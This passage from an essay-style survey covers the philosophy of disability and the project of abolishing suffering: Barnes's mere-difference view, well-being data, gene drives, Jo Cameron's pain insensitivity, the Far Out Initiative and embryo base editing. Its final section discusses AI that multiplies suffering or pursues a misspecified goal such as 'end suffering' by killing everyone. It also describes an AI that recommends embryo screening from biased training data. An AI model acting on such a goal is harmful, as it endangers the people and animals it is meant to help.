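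Elizabeth Barnes holds a more nuanced position than critics often attribute to her. In *Reply to Guy Kahane and Julian Savulescu* (2016), she accepts that disability often makes life worse in present societies, and that it has some disadvantages no reform could remove. She has limited mobility, for example, and would find running and lifting hard in any society. But she denies that such disadvantages are systematically connected to how well a whole life goes. The Olympic swimmer Michael Phelps has far more physical ability than most people, yet nobody infers that he must have a better life.

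Barnes limits the view to physical disability, including sensory disability such as blindness. In *Replies to Commentaries* (2020), she gives some reasons to treat psychological disability separately. Psychiatrists disagree about which conditions are disorders, and no blood test can confirm depression. Judgements about depression also involve meaning, because despair can be unwarranted by a person's circumstances, whereas an immune system that attacks the nerves is merely abnormal. Barnes adds that a mere-difference view of health would be "a disaster", since poor health is one of the worst effects of poverty and pollution. This is a large concession, because she also says that many disabilities consist partly of health problems.

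Barnes's main evidence is what disabled people say about their own lives. She argues by induction from the many cases in which majorities have wrongly dismissed what a marginalised group said about its own well-being, as they did with gay people in the 1950s, and caused serious harm. She also cites research showing that non-disabled people are bad at predicting how satisfied disabled people are. Forsdyke (2025), in *Well‐Being, Pain and the Mere‐Difference View of Disability*, replies that some minorities are wrong about their own good, such as groups whose members encourage one another to starve themselves thin. Barnes accepts that testimony can be mistaken, but thinks that overruling it takes very good reasons. A bigger problem for her is that disabled people disagree with one another, especially about pain.

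### Would it be permissible to cause disability?

The best-known objection to Barnes is that if deafness were as neutral as hair colour, deafening a baby would seem no worse than dyeing its hair, which would be odd but hardly a grave wrong. On the same assumption, curing a deaf baby would be pointless, or even wrong.

Barnes answers that there are other reasons not to cause disability. An adult who suddenly goes blind has to endure pain and confusion and relearn ordinary tasks. She calls these transition costs, and they can make becoming disabled a serious harm even if being disabled is not. Babies and fetuses go through little of this, so for them she relies on a principle of non-interference: people should not make drastic changes to a child's body without consent, whether to make the child disabled or non-disabled, gay or straight.

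Guy Kahane, an Oxford philosopher, and Savulescu replied that these answers do not explain why most people think causing disability is wrong. They proposed cases in which neither answer seems to apply, such as one in which someone could easily stop a natural process that is about to disable a fetus. They also argued that non-interference would forbid making a deaf infant hear. They thought the simple explanation for all the cases was that disability tends to make lives go worse.

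Barnes replied that she would expect no single explanation, because the cases differ in consent, stigma and much else. She denied that her view makes curing a child as wrong as disabling one, since only disabling exposes the child to prejudice. She added that others could defend the view without sharing her position on cures. As for the natural process, she suggested that someone who thinks it wrong to disable a fetus may also think it wrong to let a virus do so, but may feel differently about a genetic condition. That reasoning protects the body the fetus already has, but it is unclear why that body deserves protection if the alternative would be just as good.

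Barnes had a stronger reply to one of Kahane and Savulescu's examples. They had said that a pregnant woman should not take thalidomide for morning sickness if she knows it will deform her child's limbs. Barnes pointed out that about 40% of the infants born with the drug's effects died within a year, so anyone can condemn its use whatever they think of disability. But Kahane and Savulescu had also mentioned a drug that would make a child deaf and blind, and her reply would not apply to that drug if we stipulate that it kills nobody. Andrić and Wündisch (2015), in *Is It Bad to Be Disabled?*, add that Barnes cannot just show that her view often forbids causing disability, because the objection succeeds if her view permits even some cases that are plainly wrong.

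The objection does not prove the bad-difference view, because a person can be more certain that deafening a baby is wrong than of why it is wrong. But it does show that the mere-difference view is at a disadvantage, because its defenders must explain case by case why such acts are wrong, while their opponents can give one explanation for all of them.

Those opponents had seldom stated their own view carefully. Crawley (2022), in *What Is the Bad-Difference View of Disability?*, compared six versions and found that the best one is a claim about probability, that a disabled person is likely to be worse off, all things considered, than they would have been without the disability, even if nobody discriminated unjustly. This version allows for most disabled people having good lives, and for exceptions such as a man whose disability keeps him from being conscripted into a dangerous war. Crawley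 argues that Barnes does not address it, because she attacks the claim that disability makes people worse off "by itself" or "automatically". That seems right about the wording, but Barnes also denies any systematic connection between a disability's disadvantages and well-being, which bears on what is likely.

In *Disability, Options and Well-Being*, Crawley defends a common reason for believing the probabilistic version, which is that disability reduces a person's valuable options. Kahane and Savulescu had observed that a hearing person can learn sign language but a deaf person cannot listen to classical music. Barnes called this simplistic, because Deaf people describe sensory and social experiences that hearing people do not have. She also denies that having more options makes a life better, since Ebenezer Scrooge has far more options than his poor clerk Bob Cratchit but not a better life.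 Examples like this do not show that options make no difference on average.

### Pain and the ableist conflation

The philosopher Joel Michael Reynolds thinks the whole debate starts from a bad habit of thought. In *I'd rather be dead than disabled*, Reynolds (2017) calls it the ableist conflation and breaks it into four steps. People assume that disability is the lack of a natural good, that lacking such a good is a harm, and that harm either is or causes pain and suffering. They conclude that disability brings suffering. The weakest step is from harm to suffering, because a person born without a sense of smell may be missing something good and never feel bad about it.

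Reynolds accuses most transhumanists of this conflation and says they typically want to eradicate disability. His main example is a 2015 newspaper article in which the psychologist Steven Pinker warned that delays in biomedical research could mean "death, suffering, or disability for millions of people". Reynolds concedes that Pinker does not say in that sentence that disability is a kind of suffering. The charge only partly fits Pearce, because his claim about the happiness of paralysed people contradicts the conflation.

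In 2020 Reynolds warned against lumping together disabilities that involve suffering and those that do not. Disability scholars can also make the opposite mistake. In *The Life Worth Living* (2022), Reynolds admits that most scholars in his field have avoided the problem of pain, and says that they need to study how pain and disability are related as well as insisting that they are different.

Forsdyke's case against Barnes centres on pain. Blindness does not hurt, but for some people chronic pain is the disability itself. Barnes quotes the activist LaSpina, who is proud of being disabled "with whatever pain there is". The philosopher Thomas Nadelhoffer, who also lives with chronic pain, would give anything for a treatment, even years of his life, and reports that 30% of sufferers struggle with thoughts of suicide. Forsdyke argues that a woman whose pain rises from 2 out of 10 to 9 does not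 gain a correspondingly richer disability culture or stronger character. He concludes that some disabilities are mere differences for some people and bad for others, and that no general verdict on "disability" will be accurate. For pain, his conclusion is clearly better than either general view.

### What disabled people report

Writers who say, as Pearce did in 2007, that paralysed people typically regain their earlier happiness within six months often rely on a 1978 study by Philip Brickman, Dan Coates and Ronnie Janoff-Bulman, which gives the claim little support. The researchers interviewed 29 people recently paralysed in accidents, 22 lottery winners and a comparison group of 22 people who had experienced neither event. On a scale from 0 to 5, the paralysed group's average rating of their present happiness was 2.96, and the comparison group's was 3.82. The paralysed group's average was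 above the midpoint, which surprised many readers, but they were clearly less happy than the comparison group. The sample was also small, and nobody had measured the paralysed group's happiness before the accidents.

In 1999 Gary Albrecht and Patrick Devlieger reported what they called the disability paradox. They interviewed 153 disabled people, and 54.3% of those with moderate to serious disabilities rated their quality of life as good or excellent, although outsiders would expect them to be miserable. This is good evidence that a disabled life need not be a bad one. But nearly half did not rate their quality of life that highly, and the interviews could not show how the same people would have felt without their disabilities.

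Panel studies question the same people every year, so researchers can compare their well-being before and after they become disabled. In 2007 the psychologist Richard Lucas used two such studies to follow 679 Germans and 272 Britons who developed long-term disabilities. Their well-being fell by between 0.40 and 1.27 standard deviations, depending on the sample and the severity of the disability, and recovered little in the following years. If well-being follows a bell curve, a person who began in the middle would drop below about 66% of the population after the smaller fall and about 90% after the larger.

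Andrew Oswald and Nattavudh Powdthavee were more optimistic in 2008. Using British panel data, they estimated that people recover about half of the life satisfaction they lose after a moderate disability and about 30% after a severe one. Even on these figures, most people with severe disabilities do not return to their earlier level, so Pearce's statement is too strong. He could reply that life satisfaction is a judgement about one's life, not mood, but he would then need separate evidence about mood.

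These results do not refute Barnes. They concern people who became disabled and leave out people disabled from birth. The people studied lived in societies that often exclude disabled people, and many also lost income or were in pain. But the results make it hard to maintain that people adapt fully to any disability, and they give the probabilistic bad-difference view some support, though nobody knows how much of the fall would remain in a just society.

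Averages also hide large differences between conditions. In 2013 Martin Binder and Alex Coad examined about 100,000 observations from the British panel and found the largest losses of well-being among people with alcohol or drug problems, followed by people with anxiety, depression and other mental illnesses, and then people with stroke and cancer. They also found that well-being fell sharply when health got worse but rose only weakly when health improved. Paul McNamee and Silvia Mendolia found a large loss from chronic pain in a 2014 study of Australian panel data. So in several of the conditions that reduce well-being most, feeling bad is part of the condition.

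### Where ending suffering would end disability

If mood depends mainly on a person's set-point, Pearce's proposal could end suffering without ending deafness or paralysis. He can also accept Lucas's results. Suppose paralysis permanently lowers a woman's ordinary mood from 3 to 1, and a later treatment raises everyone's mood by 10. Her mood is then 11, but would have been 13 without the paralysis. On this measure the paralysis still leaves her worse off, as the bad-difference view predicts, but she does not suffer. Abolitionists therefore do not need to decide whether Barnes is right.

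Depression is different because it consists mostly of low mood. A treatment that made persistent low mood impossible would end depression as we know it, and with it a disability that some people may regard as part of who they are. Chronic pain is similar when the pain is the whole condition. Many physical disabilities fall in between. In rheumatoid arthritis, for example, a treatment that ended the pain could still leave the joints stiff and damaged. Forsdyke considers whether good enough painkillers could turn a painful disability into a mere difference, and objects that medicine cannot yet do this. Abolitionists propose to develop treatments that can. If they succeeded, Barnes's view would become more plausible for painful physical disabilities, because its clearest counterexample would be gone.

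The philosopher Amanda Askell's comparison of curing disabled people with assisting them helps show what this debate means in practice. If a woman who uses a wheelchair cannot get up the steps to her office, either a cure or a ramp would end the frustration of being shut out. The cure would also let her walk up a hill, while the ramp would help other wheelchair users and spare her an operation she might not want. Someone whose only aim is to end suffering has no reason to prefer the cure unless it relieves more distress. If the woman also has nerve pain, she needs treatment for the pain itself, because the ramp will not relieve it and a cure for her paralysis might not either. Shorter hours and a quiet room may keep a depressed man in his job but leave him feeling as wretched as before, so ending his suffering means treating the impairment itself.

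An abolitionist could also leave the steps in place and raise the woman's set-point until being shut out no longer upset her. That would end her suffering, but she still could not enter the building. Disability activists have good reason to fear this result, because officials who saw that she was content might decide that she did not need a ramp. She would still be entitled to one, because she has the same right to enter the building as her colleagues, however happy she is.

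## Gene editing, wild animals and AI: what has been tried and proposed, 2009 to 2026

Abolitionists want to end the suffering of animals as well as people, and nearly all animals live in the wild. In *Reprogramming Predators* (2009), Pearce argued that humans should eventually end predation by letting carnivorous species die out or altering them so they no longer hunt. Nobody could do this at the time. Since then, biologists have invented tools that could change whole wild populations, studied a woman who feels almost no pain, and altered single letters of DNA in human embryos.

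### Ending predation

Ecologists object that predators keep down the numbers of other animals. After fur hunters killed off the sea otters along much of the North Pacific coast, sea urchins multiplied and ate the kelp forests where fish had sheltered. If lions stopped hunting, zebra might breed until they ran out of grass, and starving is not obviously a kinder death. Pearce expected this objection and proposed contraception as a substitute for predators. Wildlife managers in South Africa already dart elephants with contraceptive vaccines. That is practical for large animals that rangers can find and count, but most animals are small and breed fast. A female cod lays millions of eggs, and if the cod population is steady, only about two of her offspring live to breed. Nearly all the others would still die young without predators.

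Pearce now hopes to reach such animals with gene drives. An animal normally passes a given copy of a gene to half its offspring. A gene drive copies itself onto the matching chromosome, so nearly all the offspring inherit it, and it can spread even if it makes its carriers somewhat less likely to survive. If a drive starts on one chromosome in a thousand, copies itself perfectly and does its carriers no harm, it will be on about 64% of chromosomes after ten generations and 98% after twelve. Twelve generations might take four years in mice and would take about three centuries in elephants. In the 2025 interview on HedWeb, Pearce said that in 1995 he would have thought the idea of remotely adjusting fertility and ending predation biologically illiterate. He had expected humans to end their own suffering first and that of marine invertebrates last, but he said gene drives might reverse the order.

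A gene drive can spread a gene, but nobody knows which genes would make a fish's life pleasant and still let it feed and escape danger. Natural selection would also work against the change. A mouse that does not fear owls will probably die sooner than one that does, so any mutation that blocked the drive would tend to spread. Andrew Hammond and colleagues saw this kind of resistance evolve in caged mosquitoes in 2017. Pearce's proposal would therefore require removing the owls first or correcting the mice indefinitely. A mistake would be hard to undo, because animals carrying a drive breed and cross borders.

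Sue Donaldson and Will Kymlicka made an ethical objection in *Zoopolis* (2011). They regard wild animals as sovereign communities whose independence humans should respect. They allow some limited help but reject a general campaign against predation. Pearce replies to objections of this sort that humans already interfere with nature on an enormous scale, for instance by clearing forests and breeding endangered big cats, so the choice is about what kind of interference to practise. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks nature is untouched, but a weaker one to Donaldson and Kymlicka, who could say that past interference is a reason to interfere less. Their own view is harder to defend in the case of the cod, since a fish that starves in its first week gets little benefit from its community's independence.

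In 2025 Pearce suggested pilot studies in artificial biospheres without predators, which he admitted were "still wholly theoretical". Until one succeeds, the ecological objection is a very strong reason not to release anything into the wild. It does not show that wild animals' suffering is unimportant, and a small trial in an enclosure would answer some of the objection.

### A woman who feels almost no pain

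Pearce's best evidence that people could live without suffering is Jo Cameron, a Scottish former teacher. At 66 she had an operation on the base of her thumb that most patients find very painful, but she needed nothing stronger than paracetamol. This made her anaesthetist curious and led to genetic tests. Habib, Okorokov and colleagues reported in *Microdeletion in a FAAH pseudogene identified in a patient with high anandamide* (2019) that she scored zero on standard questionnaires for anxiety and depression. She said she never panicked, even in a recent road accident, and that very hot chilli peppers gave her only a "pleasant glow".

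The researchers found that Cameron has a common variant of the gene FAAH, on chromosome 1. The gene makes an enzyme that breaks down anandamide, a substance the body produces that acts on the same receptors as cannabis. She also lacks about 8,000 letters of DNA just beyond FAAH, including the start of a second gene, which the team named FAAH-OUT. Her blood contained about 70% more anandamide than that of four comparison subjects.

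Mikaeili, Habib and colleagues (2023), in *Molecular basis of FAAH-OUT-associated human pain insensitivity*, then worked out how the missing DNA affects FAAH. FAAH-OUT makes no protein, but its RNA helps keep chemical tags called methyl groups off the stretch of DNA that switches FAAH on. The missing section also contains an enhancer, a sequence that boosts FAAH's activity. When the team cut the same section out of one chromosome in human kidney cells, FAAH's output fell by about half. With less of the enzyme, anandamide lasts longer. The experiments are good evidence that the deletion reduces FAAH, but experiments on kidney cells cannot show that reduced FAAH is why Cameron feels no pain.

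Cameron has done better than many people born unable to feel pain, some of whom die of their injuries in childhood. But the psychiatrist Scott Alexander goes too far when he calls her "totally fine and normal" in Astral Codex Ten's *Profile* of a company inspired by her (2024). Habib and colleagues recorded numerous burns and cuts, and she often smelled her flesh burning before she noticed an injury. She had broken a wrist without pain, and she felt none in her hip, although the joint had severely degenerated by the time doctors replaced it. She also reported long-standing memory lapses. And because researchers met her only after she had survived to 66, her case doesn't show how many people with the same condition might die young.

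If an impairment is any atypical bodily or mental condition, Cameron has one. It puts her at a disadvantage around hazards such as a hot stove, but at an advantage in most other respects. She seems to have enjoyed her life, which fits Barnes's view that a disability need not make a person worse off overall. Abolitionists want to give everyone her condition. Pearce would choose an embryo like hers, even though a clinic that screened for insensitivity to pain might reject it as defective.

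Cameron's case also bears on grief. Her first husband, who had bipolar disorder, killed himself, and she was back at work the day after the funeral. "It sounds cold," she said, but she felt that when you can no longer help one person you have to help everyone else. She taught children with special needs, had a reputation for kindness and patience, and cries at sad films. Her life is hard to reconcile with the claim by the President's Council on Bioethics that if nothing hurts, nothing matters, though the Council would say that she missed something, as Augustine would have if he had taken a drug when his mother died. Her case is weaker evidence for Pearce's gradients of bliss, at least for physical pain, because he wants to replace pain with a more pleasant signal that works as well, and Cameron's burns suggest that she often gets no signal until she smells smoke.

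### The Far Out Initiative

Joshua Michael Sparks founded the Far Out Initiative in 2023 to reproduce Cameron's condition in other people and in livestock, with Pearce as its director of bioethics. Its first plan for humans was to silence FAAH and FAAH-OUT with minicircles, small rings of DNA that enter cells and work for a few months before they degrade. A clinic on the Honduran island of Roatán was to treat wealthy customers first and use the proceeds to subsidise patients in severe pain. The company dropped the minicircles in April 2024 because they probably could not produce the intended change. For farms, it planned the "Ananda Lines", animals edited to resist suffering, whose meat would compete with meat from ordinary livestock.

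In May 2026 the company abandoned the rest. The Far Out Initiative's *The Continuation* (2026) gives several reasons, and the best documented is a drug trial. Each of 74 people with knee arthritis took either a Pfizer drug that blocks the FAAH enzyme or the ordinary painkiller naproxen for two weeks, and a placebo for another two. Compared with the placebo, naproxen lowered pain scores by 1.13 points. Pfizer's drug had no effect (scores rose by 0.04 points), although it blocked more than 96% of the enzyme's activity. The investigators stopped the trial early because it had no prospect of success.

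The Initiative says the drug raised anandamide about tenfold, far more than the 70% elevation in Cameron's blood. So raising anandamide throughout an adult's body is not enough to relieve this kind of pain. Results for mood have been no better. *Enhancing anandamide signalling through fatty acid amide hydrolase inhibition* (Couttas, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2026) reviews a trial of a similar drug in 153 people with depression and anxiety. After six weeks, depression scores had fallen by 5.2 points on the drug and 5.0 on the placebo. In another trial, Pfizer's compound did not reduce symptoms of post-traumatic stress disorder.

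None of this should have surprised the company. Pfizer's results came out in 2012, eleven years before Sparks founded the company, and Habib and colleagues mentioned the failed trials when they first described Cameron. The Initiative deserves credit for admitting the error publicly and so bluntly, which few organisations that depend on donations would do.

Its second reason is that Cameron's mutations affected her brain from the start of its development, so treating an adult could not reproduce the result. This is plausible but untested. It does not count against the livestock plan, because the company would have edited those animals as embryos. If this reason is right, the benefit would go only to people whose parents had chosen it for them before birth, and not to anyone in pain today.

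The third reason, which does threaten the livestock plan, is that her mutations may not explain her condition. A Twitter user searched the UK Biobank, a large research database, and found a few people with both of Cameron's mutations and no unusual resistance to pain. The check was informal, the sample was small, and health surveys measure pain crudely. However, Cameron's son has the deletion without the FAAH variant and reports feeling less pain than most people, though he shares many other genes with his mother. The question is open, and the company now says it should have waited for an answer before planning treatments.

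The Initiative is asking donors for $100,000 to keep going for a year. It now intends to use focused ultrasound, aimed through an opening in the skull, to calm four brain areas that it associates with chronic despair, anxiety and pain, while leaving normal responses to danger intact. This aim is more modest than abolishing suffering, and adults who are already ill might benefit. But the appeal lists no experiments. The money would pay for the founder's time, further documents, legal costs and the search for scientific partners.

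### Editing human embryos

If suffering can be prevented only from the start of life, embryo editing is the main hope, and it progressed in 2026. The older CRISPR method cuts both strands of the DNA, and human embryos repair such cuts badly, sometimes losing whole chromosomes. Base editing nicks one strand and changes a single letter. *Efficient base editing and development in human embryos without chromosomal alterations* (Jerabek, Kim and colleagues, June 2026) describes using it on PCSK9, a gene that affects cholesterol, and on two genes for fetal haemoglobin.

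The team injected the editor into fertilised eggs and later sequenced individual cells. When they delivered it as a protein, 61% of 77 cells had the intended change in both copies of PCSK9, 23% in one copy and 16% in neither. Seven of the nine embryos they could check properly were mosaics, meaning their cells differed from one another. About a third of the embryos injected with the protein reached the later stages before implantation. When the team delivered the editor as RNA, all 19 embryos stopped growing within a few cell divisions.

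The June paper reported no large deletions. By the time the study appeared in *Nature* in September, the team had found some, though far fewer than CRISPR causes. AZoLifeSciences' *Advanced Gene Editing Provides Essential Tool for Studying Early Human Embryonic Development* (2026) quotes Dieter Egli, the Columbia University biologist who led the work, as saying that it is "currently not possible" to safely edit embryos to give parents healthy children. In some experiments the edit reached every cell, but the editor also changed other sites unpredictably.

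Palmgren (2026), in *Base Editing Rewrites Embryo Genomes Precisely*, wrongly called this the first use of base editing in human embryos. Researchers in China have been base-editing embryos since 2017, according to Scientific American's *Report of gene-edited human embryos sparks worries about the technology’s future uses*. A second team, at the University of Cambridge, claims only to be the first to use the method to study what a gene does in human embryos. The team disabled a gene called NANOG and found that the embryos could not form the cells that become the body.

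Some scientists fear where the Columbia work will lead. Alexis Komor, of the University of California, San Diego, called it "a gateway to embryo editing to do enhancements". Egli disagreed because he thinks the dangers his team found make editing unjustifiable without a medical need. Pearce would welcome enhancement, and in his posts for the year he responded to the news by looking forward to "a base-edited biosphere" (Pearce, 2026).

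Pearce suggests that changing a dozen or so genes, among them FAAH and FAAH-OUT, could make unpleasant experience trivial. Even the editing would be difficult, because if each of twelve edits independently changed both copies of its gene in 61% of cells, fewer than one cell in 300 would have all twelve. Better editors may solve that, but a harder problem is that nobody knows which genes to change or whether twelve would be nearly enough. In 2019 Richard Border and colleagues tested 18 genes that psychiatrists had long linked to depression, including SLC6A4 and COMT, which are both on Pearce's list. In samples of up to 443,000 people, the 18 genes were no more strongly associated with depression than genes chosen at random. A 2025 study by the Psychiatric Genomics Consortium instead found about 700 places in the genome associated with depression, nearly all with tiny effects. Another gene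 on the list, SCN9A, can remove pain completely when it is broken, but members of a Pakistani family with that mutation also cannot smell. They therefore lack the sense that alerted Cameron when she was burning. Pearce accepts that many genes act together and that each has several effects, and he calls these "huge challenges".

Even for diseases with a single genetic cause, most couples have a safer option than editing embryos, which is to test several and implant an unaffected one. Egli says editing is "not the method of choice" when safer ways of preventing a disease exist. So the first clinical effect of better genetics is likely to be more embryo selection, which changes who is born and draws the objections that disability scholars have made since the 1990s. Base editing after birth avoids those objections because the patient already exists. In 2025, doctors used a customised base editor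 to treat a baby with a potentially lethal genetic disorder (New York Times, 2026).

### Whether AI could end suffering or multiply it

In May 2025 Pearce expected suffering to last for at least several more centuries. He said that prospective parents everywhere would have to accept gene editing, and that progress had stalled after the scandal over He Jiankui, the Chinese researcher who announced the first gene-edited babies in 2018 and went to prison. Factory farming was still spreading, and cultured meat was reaching shops very slowly. By 2026 he was asking whether AI could help end suffering this century. He still feared this was utopian, but mainly for political reasons, because the technical obstacles seemed much smaller to him than they had thirty years earlier.

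He believes that a system like AlphaFold, the Google DeepMind program that predicts the shapes of proteins, could design combinations of genes for lifelong well-being. The comparison is too hopeful, because AlphaFold learned from well over 100,000 protein structures that scientists had already worked out in laboratories. No comparable record exists of how edited genes affect a person's mood over a lifetime. AI may well speed up the search for candidate genes and safer editors, but collecting that record would still take a lifetime.

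Pearce is confident that AI will never suffer, because he thinks computers cannot have unified experience. A brain contains about 86 billion neurons, yet a person has one unified experience of a room. Philosophers call this unity phenomenal binding. Pearce asks us to imagine replacing every 1 and 0 in a computer with a speck of experience and then running the program as before. He thinks the specks would remain separate, however fast or complex the program, and he calls such machines zombies. In his view, brains unify experience because they are quantum systems, and a quantum superposition is a single state rather than a collection of parts.

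Few scientists accept this explanation. Pearce grants that superpositions of neurons would last less than a femtosecond (a millionth of a billionth of a second), which most physicists would consider far too short to matter to thought. He proposes an experiment, using the interference of matter waves, that could prove him wrong. If ordinary signalling between neurons can unify experience, his argument does not rule out that signalling inside a computer could do so too. He concedes that the abolitionist project would then be "transformed", because it would also have to cover digital minds.

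In *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2017), Kaj Sotala and Lukas Gloor argued that a superintelligent AI might run enormous numbers of sentient programs, as workers or as research simulations, without regard for whether they suffered. It could do this without being cruel, just as factory farmers can harm chickens without hating them. Sotala and Gloor also thought that a well-designed superintelligence could prevent suffering on the same scale, so they favoured research on making AI safe over simply opposing it. In 2025 Patrick Butlin and Theodoros Lappas warned that developers might create conscious systems unintentionally, and that such systems could quickly become very numerous because software is easy to copy.

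Even if Pearce is right about computers, AI could still multiply suffering in humans and animals. He says that a zombie superintelligence could fill the world with either bliss or misery "without any understanding of what it was really doing". An AI with a badly specified goal is dangerous for the same reason, and "end suffering" is a badly specified goal, since killing everyone would achieve it. Pearce knows that the phrase alarms people who work on AI risk, and says this is one reason he talks so much about bliss. But he also commented, "Sadly, I think Eliezer is wrong", about Eliezer Yudkowsky's prediction that AI will soon wipe out all life on Earth, which would also end suffering.

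A less extreme mistake would mainly harm disabled people. A health service might ask an AI to reduce suffering. If the AI had learned from its training data to equate disability with suffering, which Reynolds calls the ableist conflation, it might recommend more embryo screening where better pain relief or more home care would do more good. This could happen without anyone at the health service intending or noticing it.

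Pearce's own long-term aim applies to everyone now alive, disabled or not. When Joy asked in 2025 whether human-like minds had a place in the future, he said no. "Archaic humans" and all other animals, he said, should be "reprogrammed or retired". He did not explain what retirement would involve. In 2026 he stressed freedom of choice, but added that calling a life without suffering optional would one day sound as odd as "optional migraines" does now. He has also imagined the last people to suffer as holdouts on a reservation, victims of an ideology or a personality disorder, though he called that scenario fanciful.

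Pearce expects our descendants to regard even the healthiest people of today as ill, with "congenital hypo-hedonia and severe cognitive handicaps". Wolbring made a similar prediction in 2008, that people who went without enhancement would come to count as disabled. Pearce does not treat this as an objection.
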